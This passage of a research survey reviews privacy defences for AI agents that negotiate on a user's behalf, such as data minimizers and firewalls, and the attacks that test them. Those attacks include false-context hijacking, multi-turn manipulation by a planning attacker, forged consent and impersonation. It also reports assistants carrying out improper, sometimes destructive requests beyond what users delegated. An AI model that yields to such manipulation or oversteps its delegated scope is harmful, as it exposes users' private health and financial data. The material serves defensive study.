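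The paper gives no direct figures on the easier subset to explain why GPT-4 did worse than Gemini Ultra, but running the calculation backwards gives an estimate. GPT-4 leaked 13.2% with the minimizer and 68.6% without it, which implies that its minimizer wrongly released about 19% of private fields. The same method gives about 6% for Gemini Ultra. Some of GPT-4's apparent mistakes may be disagreements with Gemini Ultra's labels. These disagreements hardly affect the scores on plain questions, because GPT-4 as the agent refuses to share most of the disputed fields.

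### Results by field

The minimizer's mistakes were concentrated in a few kinds of data. The table below shows selected fields from the full data, with Gemini Ultra under attack. The "Withheld" column gives the share of cases in which the minimizer kept a private field out of the minimized set.

| Field | Withheld | Privacy, multiple choice | Privacy, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise hours | 40% | 92% | 100% |
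| Age | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Name | 63% | 65% | 43% |
| Gender | 73% | 73% | 39% |
| Physical health | 82% | 82% | 57% |
| Pet ownership | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Medications | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Social security number | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The minimizer never released medications or social security numbers when they were labeled private. It often released ages and names, perhaps because people are asked for them in so many ordinary transactions. The medication list in the Lisbon example therefore looks fairly safe with this minimizer, although the test included no flight-booking tasks.

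Exercise hours are an exception to the two-filter calculation. The minimizer wrongly released them in 60% of cases, but only 8% leaked in multiple choice. By contrast, the minimizer wrongly released 37% of names, and the agent disclosed nearly all of them. The calculation is reliable on average over many fields, but not for any single field.

One of the printed attacks asked for the guest's exercise hours during a restaurant booking, claiming they would show whether the guest needed a wheelchair-accessible table. Asking directly about wheelchair access would have been a better way to find out. An agent can notice this mismatch, but the limit on what it can disclose does not depend on that, because it cannot reveal a field the minimizer has withheld.

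The multiple-choice scoring is also generous, because the researchers counted a field as protected if the minimizer withheld it, even when the agent picked the true value from the options. Averaged over all fields, the hijacked agent picked the true value in about 32% of private questions, but the researchers scored only about 7% of private questions as leaks. The minimizer never released driver's licence numbers, yet the agent picked the correct one 17% of the time.

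The rule is reasonable for most fields. The test had shown the agent the true licence number, which a counterparty trying to learn it could not do. However, some correct answers may have come from released data. Bagdasarian and colleagues note that an email address can reveal a name or suggest a gender. A minimizer that withholds the name but releases an address made up of the user's first and last names has not kept the name private, and this mistake is easy to make when judging one field at a time.

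### Open-ended answers

Open-ended questions give the agent no list of options in which to recognize the right answer. On the full data, Gemini Ultra's privacy score with the minimizer fell from 96.4% on plain questions to 84.2% under attack. This drop is larger than in multiple choice and looks like evidence that the design is weaker in realistic conversation.

Much of it comes from the scoring. For a private question, the researchers compared the agent's reply with the phrase "Refuse to answer" and counted any other reply as a privacy failure. Pet ownership scored only 30% even though the minimizer withheld it every time. The agent can't have copied the user's pets from the vault, so it must have invented an answer, guessed one from other details or refused in different words. An invented answer is a successful defence under the study's own threat model but a failure in the open-ended score.

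The minimizer wrongly released 10.4% of private fields, and no question can make the agent copy out more than that. But 15.8% of the open-ended replies to private questions counted as failures, so at least a third of those failures can't be values copied from the corresponding field in the vault. The score can therefore be misleading. The paper also tried three other ways of comparing texts, which gave scores between 83.5% and 85.5%, but they have the same problem because they all treated a refusal as the only correct reply.

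Invented answers can still harm the user. An agent that falsely says its user has a dog when booking a hotel may cost the user a cleaning fee, and a made-up medical detail could be dangerous in a clinic. The open-ended test shows that a false context can make an agent answer when it has no data, and the minimizer does not prevent this.

### Changing the privacy directive

In most tests, both models had a directive to share what the goal required. Bagdasarian and colleagues also tried other directives while keeping the original labels. One, called "Positive vibes", also allowed personal facts that would make the interaction more pleasant. A stricter one, which they call "Minimal" when discussing the results, allowed very little. That name isn't in the paper's list of directives, where the closest match is "Essential". It permits details such as a name or address, favourite things when asking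 for recommendations, and only overall health status in healthcare.

The paper shows these scores in a chart without printing the exact values. The permissive directive raised utility and lowered privacy under attack. The strict one lost utility on plain questions but protected data well under attack. With the permissive directive, the attack itself lowered privacy by only about 3 to 4 points. The researchers put the effect of differing directives and harder data at roughly 5 to 7 points, which they regard as limited.

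The permissive directive has a lower privacy score partly because the minimizer obeys it. A user who allows friendly personal details has agreed to share more than the goal requires, but the fixed labels still count each extra detail as a leak. The result is more useful as evidence that the minimizer follows its directive than as a measure of privacy. The hijacked agent in the alien invasion example cited its directive as a reason to disclose, but AirGapAgent's minimizer applies the directive before the adversary can offer an interpretation of it.

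### Later tests and newer models

Other researchers still cite the 2024 results. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, a survey from November 2026, repeats Gemini Ultra's scores from the easier subset. Later researchers have borrowed the design or studied the judgment it relies on, usually in a different setting.

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested Privasis and PrivacyChecker, two filters modelled on AirGapAgent, among other defences. Its benchmark has 265 workplace scenarios in which several employees share one agent system. Nobody attacks the system, so any leaks come from its own mistakes. For example, an agent scheduling a meeting needs to know that a colleague is busy from ten to eleven, but not that the reason is a medical appointment.

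Gupta and colleagues found that even state-of-the-art models did not reliably filter out inappropriate information in the designs they studied. Every measure that reduced violations also reduced usefulness. The agents passed on inappropriate details more often when the details looked relevant to the task. The 2024 minimizer had similar trouble with ages and exercise hours. Human annotators checked the benchmark's labels, a step the 2024 study lacked, and agreed with 86.5% of the judgments about what was appropriate.

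A related problem is that people can include more about themselves in chatbot prompts than the model needs. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) measured how much private detail could be removed from such prompts before the answers got worse. More could be removed when the model was more capable. But current models had difficulty predicting the least information a prompt needed to disclose, which is close to what a minimizer has to do.

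Training a model specifically to minimize data may help. Bagdasarian and colleagues suggested smaller, dedicated minimizers as future work, and *Minim* (2026) describes a local filter for the text outlines of screens that agents read when they operate software. The filter scored 0.101 on a measure of leaked sensitive content that the task did not need, compared with 0.194 to 0.312 for general-purpose models given only a prompt. It preserved almost as much useful content, scoring 0.949 against 0.951 to 0.966. It kept about 12% of the screen elements, while the general-purpose models kept about 26% to 35%.

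These later results concern ordinary errors in selection. Abdelnabi and colleagues, however, tested an adapted AirGapAgent against hostile counterparties in multi-turn conversations, with GPT-5 as the assistant, and 67.3% of the privacy attacks succeeded.

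## What an isolated minimizer still releases

If the minimizer has already released the data a counterparty wants, the counterparty can ask the agent for it and doesn't need to influence the minimizer. How much it can get this way depends heavily on how broadly the user worded the task.

### Task descriptions that name only a domain

Bagdasarian and colleagues tested this on AirGapAgent. Most of their experiments used specific task descriptions, such as answering a pharmacist's questions when booking a flu vaccination. In one test they cut the description down to its domain, telling the system only that it had to answer questions about health care. The counterparty asked plain questions, with no false context. Average privacy fell from 96.8% to 68.6%.

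In the table below, "withheld" is the share of private fields that the minimizer kept from the agent, and "privacy" is the share that the whole system protected.

| Task | Withheld, full description | Withheld, domain only | Privacy, full description | Privacy, domain only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's appointment | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Flu vaccination | 94.4% | 56.7% | 99.7% | 56.7% |
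| Social worker's visit | 76.5% | 53.5% | 98.5% | 56.5% |
| Restaurant booking | 91.4% | 81.8% | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Job interview | 86.0% | 79.5% | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| Film ideas | 94.3% | 34.8% | 95.7% | 50.0% |
| Restaurant ideas | 89.0% | 37.4% | 93.1% | 53.8% |
| Vacation ideas | 88.5% | 35.2% | 95.0% | 53.2% |

The first three tasks are all in health care, so they had the same description in the domain-only test. The minimizer presumably released much the same fields for all three. Those fields suited a doctor's appointment, where most health information is relevant, but were far more than a pharmacist needs to give a flu vaccination. The recommendation tasks did worst. If the minimizer's only context is that the user wants recommendations, then favourite food, film preferences and vacation preferences all look useful, and a film recommender can get all of them.

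This is hard to call a fault in the minimizer, since a person given the same vague description might well choose the same fields. The labels still reflected the specific task, which the minimizer was no longer given.

The vague description also weakened the agent's own judgment, because the agent worked from the same description as the minimizer. With the full description, the agent disclosed about 31% of the fields that the minimizer had wrongly released. When the description gave only the domain, the averages imply that the agent disclosed about 73% of them, and in the vaccination task it disclosed essentially all of them.

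Kochar and colleagues use the term "semantic boundary problem" for the underlying difficulty of working out what data a task requires when the user has described it in ordinary language. People often give an assistant short instructions because they want it to handle the details. A request to "sort out my holiday" makes many more records look relevant than a request for a flight and a hotel on particular dates.

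### The Lisbon booking with whole fields

A minimizer that can only keep or drop whole fields can still release more than the task needs, even with a precise description. In the Lisbon booking, it releases the home address, calendar and bank records in full, although the booking needs only a small part of each.

The travel company's agent can now ask for the street address to arrange luggage collection, the calendar to look for cheaper dates, and a recent bank statement to match its offers to the user's budget. It doesn't have to invent an airline rule. If the calendar lists an appointment at a heart clinic, the company also learns something about the user's health, even though the minimizer withheld the medication list.

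A broader request would expose more data. If the user had asked the agent to plan the whole trip, past trips would help it choose activities, the employer might qualify the user for a corporate hotel rate, and the medication list would matter for travel insurance. The minimizer could then release all eight fields in the vault as relevant to the task, and AirGapAgent's guarantee would still hold without protecting any of them.

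### A benchmark with broader tasks

ConVerse, the benchmark by Gomaa and colleagues, has tasks of this broader sort. In one, the user wants help buying a home in Toronto, including finding a property, arranging a mortgage and coordinating legal services, surveys and movers. The user's salary is relevant to the mortgage but not to the movers, yet the user's assistant discusses everything with a single outside agent.

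The benchmark covers travel planning, real estate and insurance, with four invented users in each domain. In 611 of its 864 attacks, the outside agent tries to extract private data, and in the other 253 it tries to make the assistant do something harmful, such as cancelling an appointment or buying an unnecessary service. The outside agent works on the user's task and the attack in the same conversation.

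The privacy attacks target data in three tiers, according to its relation to the task:

- Unrelated data accounts for 34.4% of the privacy attacks.
- Related but private data accounts for 29.3%. A home buyer's retirement plans have some bearing on the choice of house, but an estate agent doesn't need to know them.
- Related and useful data accounts for 36.3%. Here the assistant should share a less detailed version. For example, it may say that the user needs a guest room for family visits, but not that a particular person's parents come every month from Vancouver.

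Each attack comes with a plausible reason for the request and a record of the exact text that would count as a leak. A judge model, GPT-5, compares the assistant's messages with that text. One of the researchers checked 80 of its privacy verdicts by hand and found no errors. For GPT-5's own conversations, the measured success rate was 88.5% with GPT-5 as judge but 81.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Without a minimizer, assistants leaked data most often when it was related to the task. In the insurance domain, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 94.1% of the time for related and useful data, 83.2% for related but private data and 57.7% for unrelated data. Attacks seeking health data succeeded 96.2% of the time in insurance and 50.0% in real estate, where a question about someone's health is more obviously out of place.

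### The minimizer's results on travel planning

Abdelnabi and colleagues adapted AirGapAgent to this benchmark. The task was travel planning, including activities, restaurants, preferences and insurance. Before the conversation began, a language model decided whether each item in the user's data was relevant to the task, and the system either passed the item on in full or blocked it. GPT-5 then talked to the outside agent using only the items that had passed.

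With the adapted minimizer in place, attacks succeeded 67.3% of the time overall. The rate was 76.2% for related and useful data, 66.7% for related but private data and 64.6% for unrelated data. Without any filter, attacks on GPT-5 in the travel domain succeeded 88.5% of the time, so the minimizer prevented only about a quarter of the leaks.

The published percentages match a total of 110 attacks, which succeeded in 16 of 21 cases in the useful tier, 16 of 24 in the private tier and 42 of 65 in the unrelated tier. These groups are too small to show that useful data was more exposed than unrelated data. The high rate for unrelated data is more surprising because the filter checked only relevance. This is probably because the users' data includes emails that mix relevant and private details, and the filter could only pass or block each email whole.

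### Why the 2024 results were so much better

In the 2024 study, only 6.8% of private values leaked from Gemini Ultra's AirGapAgent under attack, compared with 67.3% in the later test. The later test's broad travel task probably explains much of the difference. When Bagdasarian and colleagues gave the minimizer only the domain, it wrongly released 64.8% of the private fields in the vacation task. A counterparty that extracted all of them would have come close to the later figure. The comparison is rough because the domain, "recommendations", is even vaguer than travel planning with a list of what it includes. Nobody has run the ConVerse attacks with narrower tasks to isolate the effect.

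The adaptation also changed the question put to the minimizer. The original question was whether the user should reveal a field, given a directive to share what the goal required. The adapted question was whether an item was relevant. Past trips are relevant to planning a holiday, but a travel company doesn't need them, so a model could answer both questions correctly and release more under the adapted one.

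The data in the original test was also much easier to separate than the contents of an inbox, because it consisted of 26 named fields with short values. The adversary in that test could ask only one question, while the outside agent in ConVerse can return to a subject later in the conversation.

Differences in scoring explain less than they might seem to. The 2024 study counted releasing a complete value as a success whenever the field was appropriate to share. ConVerse counts it as a leak if a vaguer version would have been enough, but only in the useful tier. Excluding that tier, 58 of 89 attacks still succeeded, or about 65%.

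The result also calls for caution because Abdelnabi and colleagues were comparing AirGapAgent with their own system, which they had a strong incentive to tune more carefully. But Eugene Bagdasarian, who led the work on AirGapAgent, is one of their co-authors, so they probably didn't misunderstand its design when they adapted it. The 67.3% is best taken as the result for a simple relevance filter on a broad task. It doesn't show how a minimizer with the original directive and a narrow task would have done.

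A test by a third group suggests that how much a minimizer helps depends heavily on the kind of task. In *Indistinguishable Agents*, He, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran AirGapAgent with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on shopping and messaging tasks. In the harder shopping tasks, the share of sessions in which the agent mentioned a sensitive detail fell from 50.0% to zero. In messaging, it fell only from 61.5% to 57.7%. The shopping requests mixed an errand with plainly unnecessary background. In one, a user looking for cheap gardening gloves also mentioned a daughter's opioid addiction. A minimizer can easily drop such details, but the records used to write a work message often contain the private fact alongside the information the message needs.

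The minimizer improved privacy in the shopping tasks, but the agent completed only 35.2% of the harder ones with it, compared with 58.6% without it. The store's assistant in those tasks would recommend a suitable product only after hearing at least half of the requirements, so the agent could not get a recommendation if the minimizer had removed too many of them.

### Turning the counterparty's prose into fields

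Abdelnabi and colleagues instead proposed a system with two firewalls. One restricts what the counterparty can say to the user's assistant, and the other reduces the detail in the user's data before the assistant receives it.

The incoming firewall relies on a protocol, a fixed list of fields that a conversation in a given domain may contain. Each field has either a type or a set of permitted values. For example, a room can be standard, superior, deluxe or a suite, a star rating must be a whole number from one to five, and a price must be a number. The protocol has no field for a general message.

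Suppose the travel company's agent offers a four-star hotel in Lisbon for €120 a night and adds that the airline must review every passenger's medicines.

1. A language model converts the message into fields. It records the hotel's name, the star rating and the price, and might also create a field for the medicines request.
2. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, compares each field with the protocol. The name, rating and price pass. The medicines field isn't on the list, so the program deletes it.
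3. The program replaces the hotel's name with a label such as "hotel_1" because a hostile company could hide an instruction in a name. When the assistant replies that it wants hotel_1, the program puts the real name back.

The assistant therefore receives a star rating, a price and a label, with no indication that anyone mentioned medicines. The counterparty might manipulate the language model in the first step, but that model's output must still pass the program's check.

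This protects privacy by limiting what the counterparty can ask. The travel protocol has fields for requesting passengers' names, dietary requirements and confirmation of the budget, but none for requesting an employer's name, however good the stated reason.

Writing such a list by hand would be slow, so a language model derived it from sample conversations in which the outside agent behaved honestly. The researchers left out hostile conversations at this stage because a request for a full medical history, for example, might have led the model to add a field for one. The resulting protocols have 112 to 217 fields.

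### Reducing the detail in the user's data

The second firewall handles the user's records. When the assistant looks something up, a separate language model rewrites the result according to a set of rules. If *x* is the raw data and *R* the rules, the assistant receives

*x̃* = *F*(*x*, *R*)

where *F* is the firewall and *x̃* the rewritten data. Neither the counterparty's messages nor the assistant's query is an input to *F*, so the firewall is isolated in much the same way as AirGapAgent's minimizer.

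The rules can allow a detail, make it vaguer or block it. In the paper's travel example, medical checkups on two dates in June become two dates when the traveller is unavailable. The rules allow a food allergy and the trip's budget, but block records of earlier spending.

Claude Sonnet 4 learned these rules from pairs of conversations from two users in each domain. Each pair had one conversation with an honest outside agent, which showed what a task needed, and one with a hostile agent, which showed what attackers tried to get. The researchers thought that honest examples alone would make the rules too permissive and that hostile examples alone would make them block useful data.

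AirGapAgent's minimizer reads the task description *t* each time. *F* doesn't, because its rules are already set for the whole domain. This prevents a vaguely worded request from loosening the rules, but it also means they can't be tightened for a precise one. Someone who wants only a train ticket gets the same travel rules as someone planning a family holiday, so the assistant may still learn about a food allergy irrelevant to the ticket. The system keeps the broad context that caused problems for AirGapAgent and limits the harm by releasing less detail.

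### Results with one firewall and with both

The researchers tested each part separately on GPT-5 in the travel domain. Coverage is the share of required elements, such as transport and accommodation, that appeared in the final plan.

| Protection | Successful privacy attacks | Plan rating out of 10 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 8.07 | 96.6% |
| Less detailed data only | 29.3% | 8.38 | 98.8% |
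| Converted messages only | 20.7% | 8.55 | 95.6% |
| Both | 7.8% | 8.42 | 95.6% |

Converting the messages alone helped slightly more than reducing the detail alone, even though it left the assistant with all the user's raw data. Much of the leakage evidently depended on the counterparty being free to ask for anything and give a reason. The two protections also work well together. With both, 7.8% of attacks succeeded, close to the roughly 6.8% expected if each removed the same share of leaks regardless of the other.

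In the direct comparison, attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time against the two firewalls and 67.3% of the time against the adapted AirGapAgent. By tier, the firewalls let through 23.8% of attacks on related and useful data, 4.2% on related but private data and none on unrelated data.

The firewalls also converted the counterparty's messages and the adapted AirGapAgent did not, so that comparison can't show how much of the gain came from coarsening. The 29.3% from the test without converted messages is a fairer figure for coarsening, although that test covered four users and the AirGapAgent test covered only two of them. Coarsening still looks much better than all-or-nothing release, but some of the benefit probably comes from the learned rules, which drew on examples of the attacks, while the relevance filter had none.

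The comparison also used the same two users whose conversations had supplied the rules. This seems to have mattered little. In a separate test with GPT-5, attacks succeeded 6.4% of the time for those two users and 9.1% for two others.

Across all three domains, the firewalls reduced successful privacy attacks on GPT-5 from 84.7% to 10.2%, and on Claude Sonnet 4 from 72.9% to 16.8%. GPT-5's plans received slightly higher ratings, but their coverage of what the user wanted fell from 96.6% to 91.5%. The paper's summary that protection maintains or improves the quality of the work is therefore slightly overstated.

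A competing team, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), also adapted this system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*. They switched off the part that coarsens the user's data and used the other part to check outgoing messages, which it doesn't do in the original design. The adapted system completed only 25.1% of harmless tasks in their test.

### The Lisbon booking with coarsened fields

For the Lisbon booking, a minimizer that can rewrite values would release much less than one that can only keep or drop whole fields.

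| Field in the vault | Whole-field release | Coarsened release |
|---|---|---|
| Full name | Full name | Full name |
| Passport number | Passport number | Passport number |
| Home address | Street address | Departure city |
| Calendar | Every appointment | Free dates next month |
| Bank records | Balances and purchases | A price range for the trip |
| Past trips | Nothing | Nothing |
| Medication list | Nothing | Nothing |
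| Employer | Nothing | Nothing |

If the travel company's agent asks for the street address to arrange luggage collection, the user's agent can give only the city. If the company's agent asks about a busy Thursday, the user's agent can reveal only that the user isn't free, because it has no record of the heart clinic. The company still gets the information it needs to sell the flight and the room.

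The name and passport number can't be coarsened because the airline needs the exact values. The example travel rules from Abdelnabi and colleagues block all passport details, which would stop the Lisbon flight booking. Their benchmark doesn't expose this problem because its tasks end with a plan, before anyone issues a ticket. A working system would need a rule that releases the number when the user buys the ticket but withholds it while the agents are comparing hotels.

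### Leaks that remain after coarsening

The researchers examined every privacy attack that got past both firewalls and found that two problems explained nearly all of them. The more common problem was that the assistant shared the right sort of information in too much detail. For example, it disclosed that a traveller liked rock climbing and scuba diving when "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough. Whether that is a serious leak is debatable, since a company would need to know that a traveller wants to go diving in order to arrange it.

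The other problem was free text inside a permitted field. The rules allowed a claim history because an insurer has a legitimate interest in recent claims. But the records also described particular pieces of equipment and the amounts claimed for them, and those details went through too. This is a smaller version of the mixed email problem. None of the leaks the researchers analyzed happened because a counterparty had defeated the program's check or influenced the rules.

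Coarsening can also produce false information. In one of the paper's insurance examples, a user pays €95, €45 and €180 a month for three policies, a total of €320. The firewall summarized this as €100–200 a month, and the assistant asked for quotes in that range. The judge rated the disclosure 9 out of 10 for appropriateness because it considered how much the assistant had revealed, not whether the summary was correct. In the Lisbon booking, a similar mistake could lead the company to offer only hotels that are too cheap or too expensive.

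Language models may also generalize details that they should remove. When models in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* wrongly predicted how little a prompt had to disclose, they tended to replace private details with more general descriptions, which still shared too much. For example, replacing a diagnosis with a vague reference to a health condition reveals less, but a hotel may not need to know about the condition at all.

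General wording doesn't always conceal the fact behind it. In one study, researchers created pairs of users with the same shopping task but different private circumstances, then had a second model guess from the agent's behaviour which user the agent was serving. The guesses were better than chance even in sessions where a judge had found no sensitive detail. In one case, the user had described a spouse's gender transition, and the agent told the store that the customer was going through "a personal transition". Several vague facts, such as a region, a family's size and a rare allergy, can also identify a person when combined.

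The protocol works best in domains where most messages consist of prices, dates and choices from a list. Abdelnabi and colleagues expect more difficulty in programming help or open-ended collaboration, where more of the content must be free text. Replacing a hotel's name with a label does no harm, but an assistant can't fix a program if a label has replaced the code. The coarsening firewall should transfer more easily because its rules concern the user's own records and don't depend on the structure of the conversation.

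## Pressure that builds over several turns

The 2024 tests of AirGapAgent let the adversary ask one question and get one answer. A real booking takes more turns, because the travel company's agent offers flights, the user's agent picks one, and the two then settle dates and prices. Each turn gives the company's agent another chance to ask for private information.

### What another turn gives an attacker

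An attacker that can send several messages can use each refusal to adjust its false context, while one limited to a single message has to guess what will work. If the user's agent replies that a hotel doesn't need medical details, the company's agent can ask again and claim that the airline needs them.

The company's agent can also introduce a reason before using it. While listing baggage rules, it might mention that some airlines check passengers' medicines. The user's agent has nothing to refuse, because it hasn't been asked for anything. Ten messages later, the company's agent requests the medication list and cites the earlier rule, which already seems settled.

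Answers that are harmless separately can also reveal private information together. An agent that won't name an illness may still confirm that the traveller needs a fridge in the room, regular mealtimes and a pharmacy nearby. A hotel could reasonably want to know each of these, but someone who learns all three might guess that the traveller takes insulin.

### An automated attacker that plans ahead

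Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025), in *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*, built an automated attacker to measure how much these advantages matter. They call the method CMPL, short for Conversational Manipulation for Privacy Leakage. The attacker has three parts, all run by a language model:

1. The planner reads the conversation so far and decides what to try next. One version works through a list of three to six sub-goals. The other, called reactive, chooses only the next tactic.
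2. The question writer turns the plan into a polite message that fits the task.
3. The predictor, which only some tests used, guesses the secret from what the agent has revealed. It guesses 20 times from resampled versions of the conversation, and the attacker commits to an answer only if enough of the guesses agree.

A separate model, the auditor, knows the secret and ends the conversation when it leaks.

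The target agent ran on Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model. It had an invented person's full profile and instructions on what it could and could not disclose. In one scenario, it represented a hospital and helped an insurer verify a claim. In the other, it used a job candidate's calendar to schedule an interview. Each condition covered 20 people and allowed up to 100 turns.

| Secret | Repeated single questions | Earlier multi-turn attack | CMPL's two versions |
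|---|---|---|---|
| Family medical history (insurance) | 15% | 55% | 65% and 75% |
| Confidential meetings (scheduling) | 0% | 0% | 35% and 45% |
| Other job interviews (scheduling) | 0% | 0% | 55% and 55% |

Bagdasarian and colleagues designed the attack that asked single questions. Das and colleagues gave it as many attempts as the other attackers had turns, but it started over each time. The number of attempts therefore can't explain the difference between 15% and 75%. The successful attacker remembered earlier answers and built on them.

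Each condition had 20 people, so each person accounts for five percentage points. A rate of 75% means 15 people, and 15% means three. The auditor missed one leak of family history for each version of CMPL, so those two rates are slightly too low.

One of the printed conversations shows how an attacker can use an early question to set up a later one. The attacker, on the insurer's side, first asked about lifestyle or family factors, supposedly to make its record of risks complete. The agent answered that the file showed no family history of coronary disease. The attacker then claimed that new guidelines on genetic testing sometimes required hereditary markers, and asked whether the file contained any. The agent disclosed an early fatal heart attack on the mother's side.

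Most successful attacks relied less on false claims than on questions and direct requests. When a language model classified the attackers' strategies, pointed and systematic questioning was the most common, at 40% to 50%. General questions and direct requests for the secret came next, at 20% to 30% each. Appeals to authority appeared only occasionally, and only in the insurance scenario. An agent that has learned to distrust invented rules could still reveal the secret over a series of ordinary questions.

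Larger attacking models also did better against the same agent. The version with sub-goals obtained the family history in 55% of cases with an 8-billion-parameter model, 65% with a 32-billion-parameter model and 90% with a 70-billion-parameter model. The 32-billion-parameter model comes from a different model family than the other two, and the difference between 55% and 65% amounts to only two people.

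The predictor was useful when the secret was a mental health condition. The attacker with sub-goals identified the condition for 70% of people, and the reactive attacker for 60%. In one case, the attacker correctly inferred depression after the agent mentioned a prescription for sertraline, an antidepressant, without naming a diagnosis. But the attacker also wrongly diagnosed everyone in the test who had no mental health condition, because it read too much into general talk about depression or anxiety. An insurer acting on such a guess could harm someone whose agent had disclosed nothing.

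### The risk per turn

Suppose that each turn has the same chance *g* of causing a leak, whatever happened before. The chance of at least one leak by turn *t* is then

1 − (1 − *g*)<sup>*t*</sup>

If *g* is 0.02, the chance is about 10% after five turns, 18% after 10 and 64% after 50. An agent that looks safe in a test with one question may therefore be unsafe in a long conversation.

Das and colleagues also use this formula in reverse, calculating the constant rate *g* that would have produced the share of conversations that had leaked by turn *t*. In the test on confidential meetings, this rate peaked at around 10 to 20 turns for the attacker with sub-goals. For the reactive attacker, it started high and then fell.

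With an honest counterparty, agents finished their tasks in two to five turns. The attackers usually kept the task from finishing until they had the secret, so a limit on the number of turns looks like a defence that would rarely interrupt honest tasks. It should work best against an attacker that builds up slowly, because a reactive attacker does more of its damage early.

A constant *g* is a simplification because turns aren't independent. The attacker learns from each answer, and the agent's later replies depend on what it has already said. A constant rate that produced 75% leakage by turn 100 would produce only 24% by turn 20, but in the experiments most successful attacks were over within 10 to 20 turns. A constant rate therefore understates the risk in early turns and overstates it in later ones.

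Das and colleagues suggest that the rate falls because attackers run out of ideas, or because agents become more guarded once the attacker's intent is obvious. The mix of cases may also matter. If some agents give way easily, they leak first, and only conversations with more resistant agents continue. The average rate would then fall even if no attacker or agent had changed its behaviour.

### Forged consent and impersonation

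The CMPL attacker adapts within one conversation. In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, Zhang and Yang (2025) had a language model study whole conversations and rewrite the attacker's instructions between conversations. They did the same for the defender, alternating between the two. Each simulation had a person whose data was at stake, an agent that held the data and an agent that tried to obtain it. The agents communicated through imitations of applications such as Gmail and Messenger.

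The researchers measured leak velocity, which reflects how much leaks and how soon. A sensitive item scores 1 if the defending agent reveals it in its first action, less if the agent reveals it later, and 0 if it never does. Leak velocity is the average score across all items. It is usually somewhat lower than the share of conversations with a leak, so it is not an attack success rate.

| Attacker's strategy | Defender's strategy | Leak velocity |
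|---|---|---|
| Direct request | General instruction to protect privacy | 3.4% |
| Forged consent and false urgency | General instruction to protect privacy | 76.0% |
| Forged consent and false urgency | Explicit confirmation from the person concerned | 2.5% |
| Impersonation of that person | Explicit confirmation from the person concerned | 42.2% |
| Impersonation of that person | Identity check at every step | 7.1% |

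The impersonation needs at least two messages. Using its own account, the attacker first writes to the defending agent, posing as the person concerned and giving consent, and then sends a request that relies on this consent. The defender's rule requires confirmation, which the fake consent appears to provide. Zhang and Yang remark that such a crude trick would never work on a human. Under the last defence, the agent must check who sent each message and contact the person concerned if necessary.

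These figures come from five scenarios, which the researchers chose because direct requests leaked very little in them. In 100 other scenarios, direct requests already produced a leak velocity of 31.2%. Forged consent raised it to 49.4%, and the confirmation rule lowered it to 6.5%. Impersonation reached 32.4% after the researchers refined it for the new scenarios, and the identity checks reduced that to 4.9%. The pattern was the same as in the five scenarios, but the attacks had a smaller effect.

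The defences worked less consistently across models. The identity checks reduced leak velocity under impersonation from 6.8% to zero with GPT-4.1 as the defender, but only from 17.1% to 16.1% with the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano. The researchers suspect that weaker models can't reliably follow such a detailed procedure.

A stronger attacking model made little difference when the attacker had only basic instructions. Upgrading the attacker from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-4.1 raised leak velocity from 31.2% to 33.0%, while the same upgrade for the defender cut it to 16.5%. The attacker's small gain seems to conflict with the CMPL result, where the largest attacker did far better than the smallest. One possible reason is that CMPL gives its attacker a planner, so a more capable model has more opportunity to use its ability.

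Zhang and Yang also tried the impersonation outside the simulation. They used GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, connected to a live Outlook account. The attacker obtained someone's mental health diagnosis in three of five attempts. In the other two, the agent called the consent suspicious. Five attempts are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the trick can work on a commercial product.

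### When earlier turns protect the agent

A longer conversation can also help an agent recognize an improper request. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this in 300 scenarios involving email, code, project management and finance. In each one, a user let an assistant handle certain requests from another person but didn't say which requests were off limits. The other person asked for something outside the agreed scope, such as a destructive action, either as their first request or after one to 10 legitimate ones.

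| Model | Carried out the improper request, no history | Carried it out after legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The assistants still carried out more than 90% of proper requests, with or without the history, so they hadn't become less willing to act overall. They apparently inferred from the earlier requests what the user had meant to delegate. But the benefit varied widely, and two of the three models still carried out almost a quarter of the improper requests.

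Nobody in this test was trying to deceive the assistant, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an adversary who can shape the early interactions may use them to make a later, larger request seem normal. Legitimate requests made the models more careful, which suggests that an attacker would gain little by behaving perfectly at first. It would probably have to widen its requests a little at a time. In the Lisbon booking, the company's agent might ask about meal preferences, then allergies, and then medicines.

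### What a fixed minimized set can lose

The agents in the CMPL audit held all the data the attacker wanted. An agent behind an air gap holds only a minimized set, and if that set stays fixed, more turns cannot add fields to it. The attacker can only extract what the set already contains, using many turns to get data that a single question failed to get.

In the 2024 tests, one hijacking question extracted about two thirds of the private values that Gemini Ultra's minimizer had wrongly released, so further turns could have extracted only the remaining third. An agent that holds the whole vault has no such limit, and its losses could approach 100%. The limit is much weaker when a vague task description has already led the minimizer to release too much.

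Inference can get around the limit, since each extra turn may provide another clue like the sertraline prescription.

The minimized set also has to include some data that the counterparty shouldn't learn. The user's agent needs to know the user's budget limit for the trip to Lisbon to choose a hotel, but if the company's agent learns the limit, it can raise its prices to match. A correct minimizer would give the limit to the user's agent, so keeping it secret depends entirely on that agent.

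### Running the minimizer again

A designer might rerun the minimizer at each turn so that the agent can get fields the original request didn't suggest it would need. If the minimizer then reads the conversation, it is exposed to the counterparty's words, which removes the air gap.

Running it again is risky even if it reads only the original task description, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the minimizer has a chance *p* of wrongly releasing a particular field, and the agent keeps everything it has ever received. If the runs are independent, the chance that the agent has the field after *n* runs is

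1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

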